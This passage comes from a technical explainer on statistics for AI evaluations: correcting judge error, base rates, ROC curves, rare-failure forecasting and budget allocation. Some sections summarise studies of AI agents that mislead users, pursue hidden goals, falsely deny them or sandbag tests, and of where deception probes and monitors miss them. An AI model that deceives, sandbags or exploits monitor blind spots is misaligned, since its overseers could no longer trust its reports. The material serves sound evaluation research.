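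This correction can undo the shrinkage that equal errors cause, but it also magnifies any gap that unequal errors cause. It can't fix a reversed comparison, because dividing the gap by a positive number doesn't change its sign. For models A and B at the start of this section, using B's error rates for both would turn the false 5-point gap into a 7-point one.

Sharing error rates can be worse than leaving the scores uncorrected. In one set of Fiedler's simulations, J was 0.3 for one model and up to 0.6 for the other. At the largest difference, shared calibration was more biased than the raw scores, and its intervals contained the truth less often.

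Switching to prediction-powered inference doesn't help if the labels still come from only one model. Fiedler proves that the estimate is then unbiased only if the weight λ is 1/J, and that this weight makes the method identical to Rogan–Gladen.

### What separate labels repaired

Labelling both models' answers removed the false confidence that Qwen was ahead. In maths, every interval from the separate methods included the true difference. In biology, prediction-powered inference put Gemma ahead, even with no more labels than shared calibration had used. Separate Rogan–Gladen was useless in biology because both judges had a very low J for Gemma, which made its intervals about 100 points wide or more.

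Prediction-powered inference still put Gemma's lead in biology at 13 to 15 points, when the true lead was 4.8, and three of its four intervals missed the true value. With J this low, the estimate depends mostly on the labelled answers. The widths of Fiedler's intervals imply that Gemma was right on about 81% of the labelled biology questions and Qwen on about 68%, a gap of 13 points. The labelled third was therefore unrepresentative, presumably by chance, and the judge was too weak to correct for it.

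### One regression for graders and models

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, describe a way to study the grader and the models at the same time. The paper, from UK AISI, uses regression to predict each score from who graded the answer and which model wrote it. In a simple case, a person and an automated grader both mark answers from models A and B on a scale of 1 to 10:

predicted quality = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × model.

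The grader variable is +1 for the automated grader and −1 for the person, and the model variable is +1 for A and −1 for B. A negative β₁ means the automated grader is stricter than the person, and a positive β₂ means A gets higher scores than B. The regression also estimates cut-offs that convert the predicted quality into a score from 1 to 10. Because it is Bayesian, it gives a range of plausible values for each coefficient.

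This version assumes that the automated grader is equally strict with both models, so an evaluator couldn't use it to detect favouritism. Dubois and colleagues therefore add a separate term for each combination of grader and model. In their example, a person and two automated graders mark the answers, and each automated grader comes from the same family as one of the models. Grader A scored model A, from its own family, above the overall baseline, while grader B scored it below. That pattern suggests self-preference, but the intervals for grader A's estimates of the two models overlapped, so Dubois and colleagues call for more data before drawing a firm conclusion. Overlap is only a rough check, and an interval for the difference between the two estimates would be a more direct test.

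The data in *Skewed Score* are simulated, so this example illustrates the method but is not evidence that real graders favour themselves. The person's scores are essential because, with only the two automated graders, an evaluator could see that they disagreed about model A but couldn't tell whether one was too generous or the other too harsh.

The method suits graded scores, and evaluators can add other variables, such as response length. For yes-or-no verdicts, they can use a logistic regression that includes the human label and lets its effect vary by model, which amounts to estimating a separate sensitivity and specificity for each model.

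### A procedure for comparing two models

1. Choose a judge that isn't related to either model, if possible. Awuni and colleagues found that using a panel in which one judge was related to one of the models changed 18.5% of the outcomes, compared with a panel balanced across families. A mixed panel is safer than a single relative, although its members may share the same errors.

2. Give both models the same questions, and have people label both models' answers to a random sample of them.

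3. Estimate J, sensitivity and specificity for each model, with an interval for each difference. Fiedler recommends testing whether J differs, but J can be equal while the judge is still unfair. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 for one model, and 0.8 for both on the other, J is 0.6 in each case. Two models with a true accuracy of 50% would nevertheless score 60% and 50%. Something similar happened in Fiedler's engineering comparison with Mistral Large, where the interval for the difference in J included zero but the one for specificity did not.

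4. Estimate each model's accuracy using its own labels, usually with prediction-powered inference.

5. Keep the questions paired when calculating the interval. Take the difference between the models on each question, and resample whole questions in a bootstrap. If both models score 60% on 1,000 questions and their verdicts have a correlation of 0.5, pairing reduces the standard error of the difference from 2.2 points to 1.5. It doesn't remove any bias from unequal grading.

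6. Report the raw and corrected differences, the number of labels from each model, and whether the models shared a calibration set.

Near ties need particular caution because a small difference in the judge's error rates between the two models can reverse them. Suppose people label 100 right and 100 wrong answers from each model, and the judge has a sensitivity of about 0.9 and a specificity of about 0.8. If both models are near 50% accuracy, the judge's contribution to the gap in raw scores still has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points. A raw lead smaller than that could come entirely from the judge, even if its measured error rates are the same for both models.

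A raw difference can also be right by luck. In law, Mistral Large, as the judge, put Gemma ahead of Qwen by 2.5 points, close to the true lead of 2.6. But it had overstated both models' accuracy by about 39 points, and there was no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

Fiedler advises evaluators to weaken the claim when the diagnostics look bad, instead of picking the method that gives the most favourable answer. Even good diagnostics don't guarantee a reliable comparison. In maths, the intervals for the difference in J included zero for both judges, yet shared calibration put Qwen ahead with high confidence when the models were practically tied. The best maths estimate with Gemma 4 as the judge had an interval from −4.4 to +3.7 points. An evaluator could fairly report that the test had not shown either model to be better, and that the difference was probably less than 5 points.

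## Rare behaviours, false alarms and the choice of a threshold

A grader error rate of a few percent can reverse the ranking of two models with similar accuracy. In safety tests, the behaviour of interest may occur in fewer than 1% of runs, and false alarms can then outnumber real cases at the same error rate.

### When false alarms outnumber real cases

The chance that a flag is real depends on the base rate and on the grader's error rates. In terms of odds,

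odds that a flag is real = odds before grading × sensitivity / false positive rate.

In the earlier deception example, the base rate of 0.5% gives odds of 1 to 199 that a transcript is deceptive. A flag multiplies these odds by 45, the ratio of the 90% sensitivity to the 2% false positive rate. The odds become 45 to 199, which is a predictive value of 18%. A grader that caught every deceptive transcript would raise this only to 20%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 31%. When the base rate is below the false positive rate, about half or more of the flags are false, even if the grader misses nothing.

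The table shows the predictive value of a grader with 90% sensitivity.

| False positive rate | Base rate 5% | Base rate 0.5% | Base rate 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 70% | 18% | 2% |
| 0.5% | 90% | 47% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 82% | 31% |

A detector's reported precision therefore means little without a base rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) makes this point about tools that detect faked video and voice calls, and proposes reporting precision at a stated base rate.

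Most of the uncertainty in a corrected rate also comes from specificity. Suppose the evaluator measured the deception grader's sensitivity on only 30 deceptive transcripts and its specificity on 1,000 honest ones. In the Rogan–Gladen formula, uncertainty about sensitivity adds a margin of 0.06 percentage points, while uncertainty about specificity adds 1 point, twice the true rate of 0.5%. Reducing the margin from specificity to a quarter of a point would take about 15,400 honest transcripts, more than the 10,000 under test. Having people confirm the flagged cases is usually more practical.

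### What the area under an ROC curve can hide

Lowering a probe's threshold catches more real cases and raises more false alarms. The *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic) shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold.

Papers often summarise the ROC curve by the area under it, which equals the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. But the area counts all false positive rates equally, and someone looking for a rare behaviour can tolerate only the lowest ones. A probe that caught no positive cases at false positive rates below 2%, but all of them at higher rates, would still have an area of 0.98.

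*AgentDecept* tests agents on everyday tasks, such as returning an online purchase, while putting them under pressure to mislead the user. A language-model judge compares what each agent told the user with the record of what it did. One probe looks for falsification, meaning an explicit claim that the record contradicts. Its area under the ROC curve is 0.979, yet it catches 56.8% of cases at a 2% false positive rate and only 18.9% at 1%.

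The right-hand columns of the table show what these results would mean for 10,000 runs with a base rate of 1.7%, the share of GPT-6 Astra's runs that the judge found deceptive.

| False positive rate | Caught in the test, of 37 | Caught per 10,000 runs | False alarms per 10,000 runs | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 33 | 98 | 25% |
| 2% | 21 | 98 | 197 | 33% |
| 5% | 37 | 173 | 491 | 26% |

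Tightening the threshold from 2% to 1% halves the false alarms but loses two thirds of the detections, so a larger share of the remaining flags is false. With only 37 positives, this could be partly chance. The 95% interval for the 18.9% detection rate runs from 9% to 34%.

The predictive values may also be too high. *AgentDecept* set its false positive rates per turn, and a run has 16 turns on average, so more than 2% of honest runs could contain a false alarm at the 2% threshold. If the area under the curve was calculated from the same runs, it implies that at most about 5% of honest runs scored above that threshold, so the predictive value there is at least 17%.

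The researchers replayed Gemini's runs through a smaller open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations rather than Gemini's. The labels come from a judge, so the results measure how well the probe reproduces the judge's verdicts, including any mistakes. Detection got worse when *AgentDecept* added probes for more kinds of deception, namely concealment and evasive wording. The combined detector caught 14 of 39 cases at the 2% rate.

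### Where probes succeed and fail

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts to detect statements that a model believes are false. They tested the probes on agents that did an ordinary task while secretly pursuing another. In one set of environments, SHADE-Arena, the best probe had an area of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest language model that monitored only the agent's actions.

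Even with areas this close, detection rates can differ widely when the false positive rate is low. At a 1% false positive rate, with Qwen3.5-397B as the agent, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps towards the hidden task than a monitor based on Kimi K3. However, Hollinsworth and colleagues chose each threshold on the same harmless steps they used to measure the false positive rate, so that rate could be higher on new transcripts.

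They also tested eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The probes had to distinguish a model's false denial of its own goal from its honest denial of goals it didn't have. Five models had areas between 0.904 and 0.997, and two had areas of 0.81 and 0.83. Detection nearly failed on the eighth, called math-sandbagger, with an area of 0.63. (Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming in a test.)

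Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe may be working correctly, because this model may not believe it has the hidden goal when someone asks. They show that the area under the curve rises to 0.93 once the conversation includes an example of the hidden behaviour. This is a reasonable defence of the probe as a lie detector, but it doesn't help an evaluator who wants to know whether the model is sandbagging, because the evaluator would first need an example of the hidden behaviour.

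One of the probe's successes depended on context. The model steers customers towards a fictional cloud provider, but only when its instructions say the customer is on the enterprise tier. With enterprise customers, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials at a 2% false positive rate. With free customers, it caught only 2% of the same denials at that false positive rate, no better than chance, although the area under the curve was still 0.75. The researchers suggest that the model has no hidden goal to lie about in that setting. An audit that used only the free tier would still have found nothing wrong with a model that misleads enterprise customers.

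Evidence is mixed on whether probes add much in these tests. Across the eight models, comparing how likely the model was to admit or deny lying gave a median area of 0.913, while the researchers' most elaborate probe had a median of 0.908. Combining several methods doesn't guarantee good verdicts. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports an exercise in which auditors misclassified four of five models in the first phase and three of the five in the second. The first-phase errors included both false alarms and a miss.

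### Fewer false alarms at MagicSchool

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how MagicSchool AI, which makes AI products for schools, dealt with a large number of false alarms. Each of the company's judges looks for one kind of fault, such as mishandling a student in crisis or cutting off an answer. Over six months, the judges flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations. A second judge disagreed with 94% of those failures.

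The company made three changes to 21 of its judges. It ran many of them up to five times on each response and raised a flag only if every run found a failure. It chose a language model for each judge separately. It also rewrote most of the instructions so that doubtful or minor faults would pass.

If the runs erred independently, requiring all three to give a positive result would cut a false positive rate of 2% to less than 1 in 100,000, but it would also cut a sensitivity of 90% to 73%. Repeated runs of one judge tend to make the same mistakes, so both rates would probably fall by less.

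The team then compared the old and new judges on 2,482 synthetic cases.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Real failures among them | 24 | 43 |
| False alarms | 3,978 | 45 |
| Predictive value | 0.6% | 48.9% |

Reviewers could expect about half of the new flags to be real, instead of one in 167. The exact improvement is uncertain because the team used fixed rules to dismiss some of the old flags, while people checked all the new ones. The team also used these 2,482 cases to choose the new settings, so the judges may do worse on other cases. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* calls 20 flags for incomplete answers false alarms in one place and confirmed failures in another.

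Much less is known about the failures that the judges no longer flag. The counts don't show whether the 43 real failures include the original 24. If both audits were accurate, the old judges had missed at least 19 failures, which suggests the new ones could be missing some too. Both audits covered only flagged cases, so neither could find a failure that no judge had flagged.

The main evidence on misses is a separate set of 570 synthetic failures, with 12 to 79 cases for each judge. The new judges caught all of them, while the old ones had caught between 73% and 100%, depending on the judge. But the team designed every case to be severe and unambiguous, so the set doesn't measure how many borderline failures the new judges let through, and many of them are instructed to let such failures pass. Even for severe failures, a perfect result on 12 cases is compatible with a sensitivity as low as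 73.5%.

Someone could check a random sample of the 2,410 unflagged cases. Even if 300 of them contained no failures, there could still be about 24 missed failures among the 2,410, more than half the number the new judges found. The cases on which a judge's runs disagreed, which the company already records, would be a good place to look first.

Rohlfs and colleagues accept the risk because analysts' time is scarce and a separate system moderates conversations in real time. They say the same approach would be wrong for front-line moderation.

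### Choosing a threshold by cost

The right threshold depends on what each type of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a case is a real positive, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. Acting on the case has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and ignoring it has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

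If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, it is worth acting on any case with more than a 1% chance of being real. If the two do equal harm, the cut-off is 50%. A predictive value of 18% can therefore be high enough to justify an inexpensive review but far too low to justify suspending a user's account.

The best threshold for a probe also depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. With the *AgentDecept* results at a base rate of 1.7%, ignoring the probe is best if a miss is less than twice as bad as a false alarm. The threshold with a 2% false positive rate is best if a miss is two to four times as bad, and the one with a 5% rate is best if it is more than four times as bad. The threshold with a 1% rate is never the best of these options, although it may look like the most cautious.

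A developer can also apply the rule to a capability probe. Suppose the developer can run a short multiple-choice test on each new model before deciding whether to pay for a full evaluation of a dangerous capability. The full evaluation costs $50,000 and is always right, while missing the capability costs $5 million. About 5% of new models have the capability.

An unnecessary evaluation wastes $50,000, so C_FP is $50,000. A miss costs $5 million but saves the $50,000 evaluation, so C_FN is $4.95 million. The cut-off is then 1%, so the developer should run the full evaluation whenever the model has more than a 1% chance of having the capability.

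If the short test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, a positive result raises the chance from 5% to 30%. A negative result lowers it to 1.2%, which is still above the cut-off. The developer should run the full evaluation either way, so the short test is useless for this decision. If the sensitivity were 95%, a negative result would lower the chance to 0.3%, and the developer could reasonably skip the full evaluation.

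| Policy | Evaluation cost per model | Expected cost of misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always run the full evaluation | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Run it after a positive, 80% sensitivity | $6,750 | $50,000 | $56,750 |
| Run it after a positive, 95% sensitivity | $7,125 | $12,500 | $19,625 |

The short test becomes useful at a sensitivity of about 83%. Specificity matters less here than in monitoring, because a false alarm only leads to an evaluation that the developer would have run without the short test. But it is difficult to show that the sensitivity is high enough. To be 95% confident that it was above 83%, the developer would need about 16 models known to have the capability, even if the test detected the capability in all of them. *PACE* used only 14 models in total to fit its predictions.

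### What a clean result rules out

If a perfect grader finds no bad behaviour in 3,000 independent runs, the rule of three puts the true rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. If the grader catches only 60% of cases, the bound rises to about 0.17%. If that 60% is an estimate from catching 18 of 30 known cases, the grader's true sensitivity could be as low as 42%, which would raise the bound to 0.24%.

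Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, collect some published examples and warn that "zero is not a rate". One study found no cases of a particular misbehaviour in 2,800 runs of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini. Even with a perfect grader, that result is compatible with a true rate of about 1 in 930. OpenAI's system card for its o1 model reports that a deception monitor flagged 0.17% of responses to 100,000 synthetic prompts. A false positive rate of 0.17% could account for all of those flags.

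These bounds apply only to the kinds of prompts the evaluator sampled, and they assume that the runs are independent. Suppose the 3,000 runs consist of 100 runs on each of 30 prompts, and that 1% of all such prompts trigger the behaviour every time and the rest never do. The true rate is 1%, but there is a 74% chance that the 30 prompts include no triggers, in which case all 3,000 runs will be clean. The evaluator would then report a bound that is a tenth of the true rate.

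Even a valid bound may be too weak for a widely used model, since a bound of 0.1% allows 1,000 failures in every million conversations. Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour never observed in development is likely to become prominent at this scale. Showing that a rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 runs without a failure, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes simple sampling as infeasible for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

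### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from prompts that haven't yet produced a failure by estimating the probability that each prompt would elicit the behaviour, even when that probability is tiny. They then measure how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of prompts increases, and extrapolate the trend to larger numbers of prompts.

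The method converts each prompt's probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of the number of prompts, so the method fits a straight line to the ten highest scores.

For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with every further tenfold increase, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.2% and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. An attacker who found that last prompt would need about 60 attempts on average to trigger the behaviour.

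Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts asking for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size and forecast size, 72% were within that range. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

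The average error across all combinations was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were badly wrong. The forecasts also assume that later prompts resemble the test prompts, so attackers who adapt to the model could make the forecasts inaccurate. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, but they note that deployed models handle billions of queries a day.

Most of these experiments avoided grader error by calculating the model's probability of writing a particular harmful sentence or keyword. For behaviour with no fixed wording, an evaluator would have to sample responses and grade them. A grader with a 1% false positive rate would make a harmless prompt seem to have a 1% chance of eliciting the behaviour, which would hide the tiny probabilities the forecast depends on.

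*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes similar forecasts with 7,725 harmful queries, using estimates from 30% of them to predict the worst of the rest. The predictions were reliable, but the test was easy because the queries were paraphrases of only 309 questions, and a random split is likely to put versions of the same question in both parts.

Other recent methods make the failure more common and then calculate how rare it really is. Reichherzer and colleagues start with two versions of a model, from before and after training that suppressed a failure. They compare the probabilities the two versions assign to each next word or word fragment, and use the difference to push the model in the opposite direction from the training until the failure is frequent enough to measure. They then extrapolate back to the original model along a line, whose slope they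 calculate from how the probabilities of the failing responses change.

One example used a small model trained to compare secret tokens without leaking information through timing. Two thousand runs of the original model typically contained no failures, but the amplified model failed in 124 of 1,024. In 37 of 41 tests, the method's estimate was within a factor of three of the direct measurement. It could estimate rates of about 1 in 100,000 from up to roughly 1,000 labelled responses, whereas direct measurement can need hundreds of thousands. Amplification also makes false alarms less of a problem, because a 1% false positive rate is small compared with a 12% rate of real failures. But the evaluator needs full access to both versions of the model, and the failure rate must follow the same line all the way from the amplified model back to the original.

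Two methods avoid the need for a second version. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes sampling from the original model and repeatedly shifting effort towards unfinished responses that seem likely to end in the rare event. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a search among prompts that keeps those with the most severe responses, explores similar ones, and repeats. If each of three rounds keeps the worst tenth, the prompts left at the end represent 1 in 1,000 of the original distribution.

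This approach needs only a model's responses, and it produced estimates with as few as 200 evaluations. However, the prompts came from an artificial distribution, and the behaviours tested were excessive length and repetition. Eshra and colleagues found that the probabilities varied substantially with the prompt distribution, and they say these probabilities don't estimate how often users would see the behaviour.

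OpenAI's deployment simulations come closer to normal use because they start from real conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the company used about 1.3 million conversations and finalised its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at post-release data. According to AlgeriaTech, a news site, the forecasts were typically within a factor of 1.5 of the rate seen after release but sometimes wrong by a factor of about 10, and the method can't reliably detect behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

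A forecast can also look accurate because the same grader makes the same mistakes before and after release. Suppose a misbehaviour has a true rate of 0.1%, and the grader catches every case but has a false positive rate of 0.5%. The simulation would forecast a rate of about 0.6%, and the grader would also find about 0.6% in real use. The forecast would seem almost perfect, even though about five in six flags would be false.

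## Dividing a fixed budget among tasks, repeated runs and human labels

Finding a useful upper bound on the rate of a rare behaviour can take hundreds of thousands of runs. Few evaluators can pay for that, and even in an ordinary accuracy test they have to choose between more tasks, more runs of each task and more human labels. The best choice depends on which source of error is largest and on what the score should measure.

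### More tasks or more runs

The earlier formula for the variance of an average score has one term for differences between tasks and one for differences between runs of the same task. With n tasks run k times each, it is

variance = between-task variance / n + within-task variance / (n × k).

In this example, a model always solves 30% of a large pool of tasks, never solves another 30%, and solves each of the remaining 40% half the time, so its accuracy is 50%. The between-task variance, which is the variance of these success rates, is 0.15. A run on one of the uncertain tasks has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and a run on any other task has none, so the within-task variance averages 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. The table shows three ways to spend 1,000 runs.

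| Design | Between-task term | Within-task term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tasks, 1 run each | 0.00015 | 0.00010 | 1.6 points |
| 500 tasks, 2 runs each | 0.00030 | 0.00010 | 2.0 points |
| 200 tasks, 5 runs each | 0.00075 | 0.00010 | 2.9 points |

The within-task term depends only on the total number of runs, so repeating tasks gains nothing here and loses breadth. Repeats make sense when a new task costs much more than another run. The best number of runs per task is then

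k = √[(cost of a new task / cost of a run) × (within-task variance / between-task variance)].

If writing and checking a task costs $20 and each run costs $1, k is 3.7. With about $4,800, running 200 tasks four times each gives a standard error of 3.0 points, compared with 3.3 for running 228 tasks once each.

### What the score should measure

The standard error of 2.9 points applies when the 200 tasks are a sample from a wider pool. If the evaluator only wants to know the model's accuracy on those 200 tasks, the between-task term disappears and the standard error is 1.0 point. The smaller figure is right for a company that checks each new version of a product against the same tasks, but it understates the uncertainty in a claim about how well a model programs in general.

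Even for a fixed benchmark, it is better to run every task once before repeating any. On a benchmark of 1,000 such tasks, one run of each gives a standard error of 1.0 point. Five runs each of a random 200 tasks give a standard error of 2.6 points, because the other 800 are never run.

Measuring how reliably a model answers each question requires repeated runs, however many questions there are. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a small GPT-5.4 model on 27 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches. It answered 17 correctly in a single run. After repeated runs, the best estimate was that only 6 questions had a success rate above 90%. That estimate is more useful than the single-run score to someone who needs an agent to work reliably.

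Finding the worst case also takes repeated runs. GPT-4o mini refused 95 of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench more than 95% of the time. But Kher and colleagues estimated a 90% probability that it refused at least one request less than 2% of the time. An attacker who found such a request would succeed on almost every attempt.

### Using a few repeats to narrow the interval

Running every task once gives a good estimate of the average score but doesn't show how much the results would change on a second run. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) spend part of the budget on measuring that variation. They aim to estimate the average over a planned grid of 880 LiveCodeBench tasks with five runs each, or 4,400 results, without collecting them all.

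With a budget of 1,100 outputs, the method runs every task once and a random 220 tasks a second time. The tester fixes these choices before seeing any results, then counts how many of the 220 pairs of runs disagree. If few do, the omitted runs probably wouldn't change the average much, which justifies a narrower interval at the same confidence level.

Compared with drawing 1,100 outputs at random from the whole grid, the new method gave narrower 95% intervals on average for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction in width of 30.6%. To reach an average width of 4 percentage points, the median configuration needed 1,100 outputs with the new method and 1,760 with random sampling.

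Part of this gain comes from covering every task, because a random quarter of the grid misses about 24% of the tasks entirely. Using the count of disagreements also helps. Without it, the intervals from the same outputs would be more than twice as wide.

Elsewhere, the method rarely beat random sampling. It did so in 6 of 144 conditions on tests of AI agents with up to two attempts per run, and in 27 of 528 conditions in experiments with up to 1,000 responses per run. Skipping some LiveCodeBench tasks to allow more repeats made the intervals about 30% wider.

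The narrow interval also covers only the 4,400 planned results. Cheng and colleagues give a formula for extending it to new runs of the same tasks. If an extra 5% chance of error is allowed, the formula adds about 2 points at each end, which would double the width of a 4-point interval. Extending the interval to new tasks would require widening it further.

### Giving uncertain tasks more runs

*Neyman allocation* gives more runs to tasks with more variable results. On a fixed benchmark, a task with a standard deviation of σ and n runs contributes σ²/n to the error, and one more run reduces this by about σ²/n². The best split makes that reduction equal for every task, so the number of runs should be proportional to σ. Tasks with success rates of 50%, 90% and 99% have standard deviations of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, so they should get runs in the ratio 5:3:1.

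With 200 tasks in the same mix as before, splitting 1,000 runs evenly gives each task five runs and the score a standard error of 1.0 point. If the evaluator knew which 80 tasks were uncertain, running each of those 11 times and the others once would lower the standard error to 0.67 points. An even split would need 2,200 runs to match that. The evaluator has to average the runs within each task first, or the uncertain tasks would count for more in the final score.

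Evaluators don't know the standard deviations in advance, but they can estimate them with a pilot of a few runs per task and then allocate the rest of the budget. However, pooling all of a task's runs can bias its score. Suppose a task has a success rate of 80%, and the evaluator adds eight runs only if the first two disagree. If the first two both succeed, testing stops with a score of 100%. If they disagree, the score over all ten runs averages 74%. Over many repetitions of this procedure, the task's score averages 88%.

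Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, avoid this by calculating one average from the pilot and another from new runs, then combining them with weights chosen beforehand. Every task gets at least one new run. They also estimate each task's variability partly from results on other tasks, so that a task with only successes in the pilot doesn't look perfectly predictable.

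They tested the method on 107 combinations of a benchmark and a Qwen model, and estimated the true success rates from 1,024 recorded responses to each problem.

| Average runs per task | Variance with an even split | With the pilot method | With perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 87.2% | 40.7% |
| 64 | 100% | 66.4% | 39.3% |

The gain in precision is modest. A 12.8% reduction in variance makes the interval about 7% narrower, and a 33.6% reduction makes it about 18% narrower. The method did worse than an even split in one of the 107 combinations, by at most 2.4%.

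### When the pilot is too small

A cruder method can easily do worse than an even split. Suppose the evaluator has the same 200 tasks and 1,000 runs, runs every task twice, and treats a task as predictable if both results match. On average, 40 of the 80 uncertain tasks will give matching results by chance. The evaluator then gives one more run to each of the 160 tasks that look predictable and 11 more to each of the other 40.

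Even with the best fixed weights for combining the two stages, the standard error is about 1.14 points, compared with 1.0 for an even split, because the evaluator has spent most of the remaining runs on half of the uncertain tasks and neglected the other half. A pilot of three runs per task lowers the standard error to 0.97. With a pilot of four, the remaining 200 runs are only enough for one per task, so the allocation is even again. A budget of five runs per task is too small for this kind of adaptation to help much.

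### Repeated calls to a judge

A judge may give different verdicts when it grades the same output twice. Averaging several calls reduces this noise, but even 50 calls won't correct for a judge that is too lenient on average.

Even reducing the judge's noise may not be worth much money. In the example with 1,000 tasks run once, suppose that 0.04 of the within-task variance of 0.10 comes from the judge changing its verdict. Averaging three calls for each output would lower the standard error from 1.58 to 1.49 points. Adding about 120 tasks would do the same, so the 2,000 extra calls are worthwhile only if they cost less than those tasks. The calls might cost less if each task is a long agent run, but probably not if it is a short question.

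Repeated calls are more useful when the evaluator needs an accurate score for each individual response. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) presents a method for minimising the largest error across responses. The number of calls for each response should then be proportional to the variance of its scores, not the standard deviation, because that makes the expected error about the same for every response. The method starts with an equal number of calls for each response, then repeatedly gives the next call to the response whose average score is least certain.

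One experiment had two small models rate 1,000 responses for helpfulness, correctness, complexity and verbosity, collected 30 ratings of each, and simulated further calls by drawing from those ratings. For helpfulness with GPT-4.1 nano, the largest error after 50,000 calls was 0.27 with the adaptive method and 0.41 with an even split. With the even split, it was still 0.29 after 100,000 calls.

Saha and colleagues conclude that their adaptive method needs roughly half as many calls as an even split. Their results support this in four of the eight combinations of judge and quality. In the other four, the adaptive method with 50,000 calls was less accurate than an even split with 100,000. These budgets are large, at 50 or 100 calls per response, and the errors are measured against the judge's own average rating rather than the correct rating.

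The length of the first stage mattered here too. The successful experiments used about 20 calls per response before adapting. When the first stage used about 11, progress stalled, and by 50,000 calls the error was almost the same as with an even split. Saha and colleagues expected the even split to overtake the adaptive method after that.

*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to several judges with different prices. For each response, the best choice is the judge with the lowest product of cost and variance. A judge that costs 5 cents with a variance of 0.03 (a product of 0.15) is better value than one that costs 1 cent with a variance of 0.20 (a product of 0.20). The rule assumes that all the judges are right on average. Otherwise, it would always pick a judge that gave every response 7 out of 10, because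 that judge's variance is zero.

### Choosing each run after seeing the last

Some methods use each result to choose which prompt to run next. Kher and colleagues use one to estimate how many prompts have a success rate above a threshold, such as 90%. For each prompt, the method keeps a probability distribution over its possible success rates. It picks the prompt whose next result should most reduce the uncertainty about the count. A prompt with no successes in three runs almost certainly has a success rate below 90%, so the method runs prompts closer to the threshold instead.

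This took 43–44% fewer runs than an even split on GAIA and on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. On JailbreakBench, it saved no runs at a threshold of 95%, because nearly all the prompts behaved alike and needed many runs to confirm. At thresholds of 80% or lower, it saved 54–84%.

The adaptive method's advantage on the agent benchmarks depends on the reference used to measure error. Kher and colleagues used the estimate that their statistical model would give after all the recorded runs. Against that reference, at ten runs per prompt, the even split's error was about three times as large as the adaptive method's on both benchmarks. When the reference was a simple count of observed success rates above the threshold, the even split's error was only 2% larger on ALFWorld and 11% larger on GAIA. They note that this count is also noisy, because it uses only 20 runs per prompt. Still,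 the results mainly show that the adaptive method reaches its own final estimate sooner.

That answer can be wrong, even with a narrow interval, if the statistical model starts from a bad assumption. Suppose the evaluator initially treats every refusal rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and the system refuses each of 100 harmful prompts in all five runs. For each prompt, the statistical model gives a 26% chance that the refusal rate is above 95%. It therefore estimates that about 26 prompts meet the threshold, with a 95% interval of roughly 18 to 35, whereas the count on JailbreakBench was 95.

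The interval is so narrow because the statistical model treats the prompts as independent. It doesn't use the fact that all 100 behaved the same way, which is strong evidence that high refusal rates are common. Kher and colleagues tried five starting assumptions, including this one. When every JailbreakBench prompt got five runs, the average error under the worst assumption was 60 prompts larger than under the best. It would help to learn the typical success rate from all the prompts together, as Shen and colleagues do, and to check whether a different starting assumption changes the answer.

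### Why a weak judge can at most double the labels

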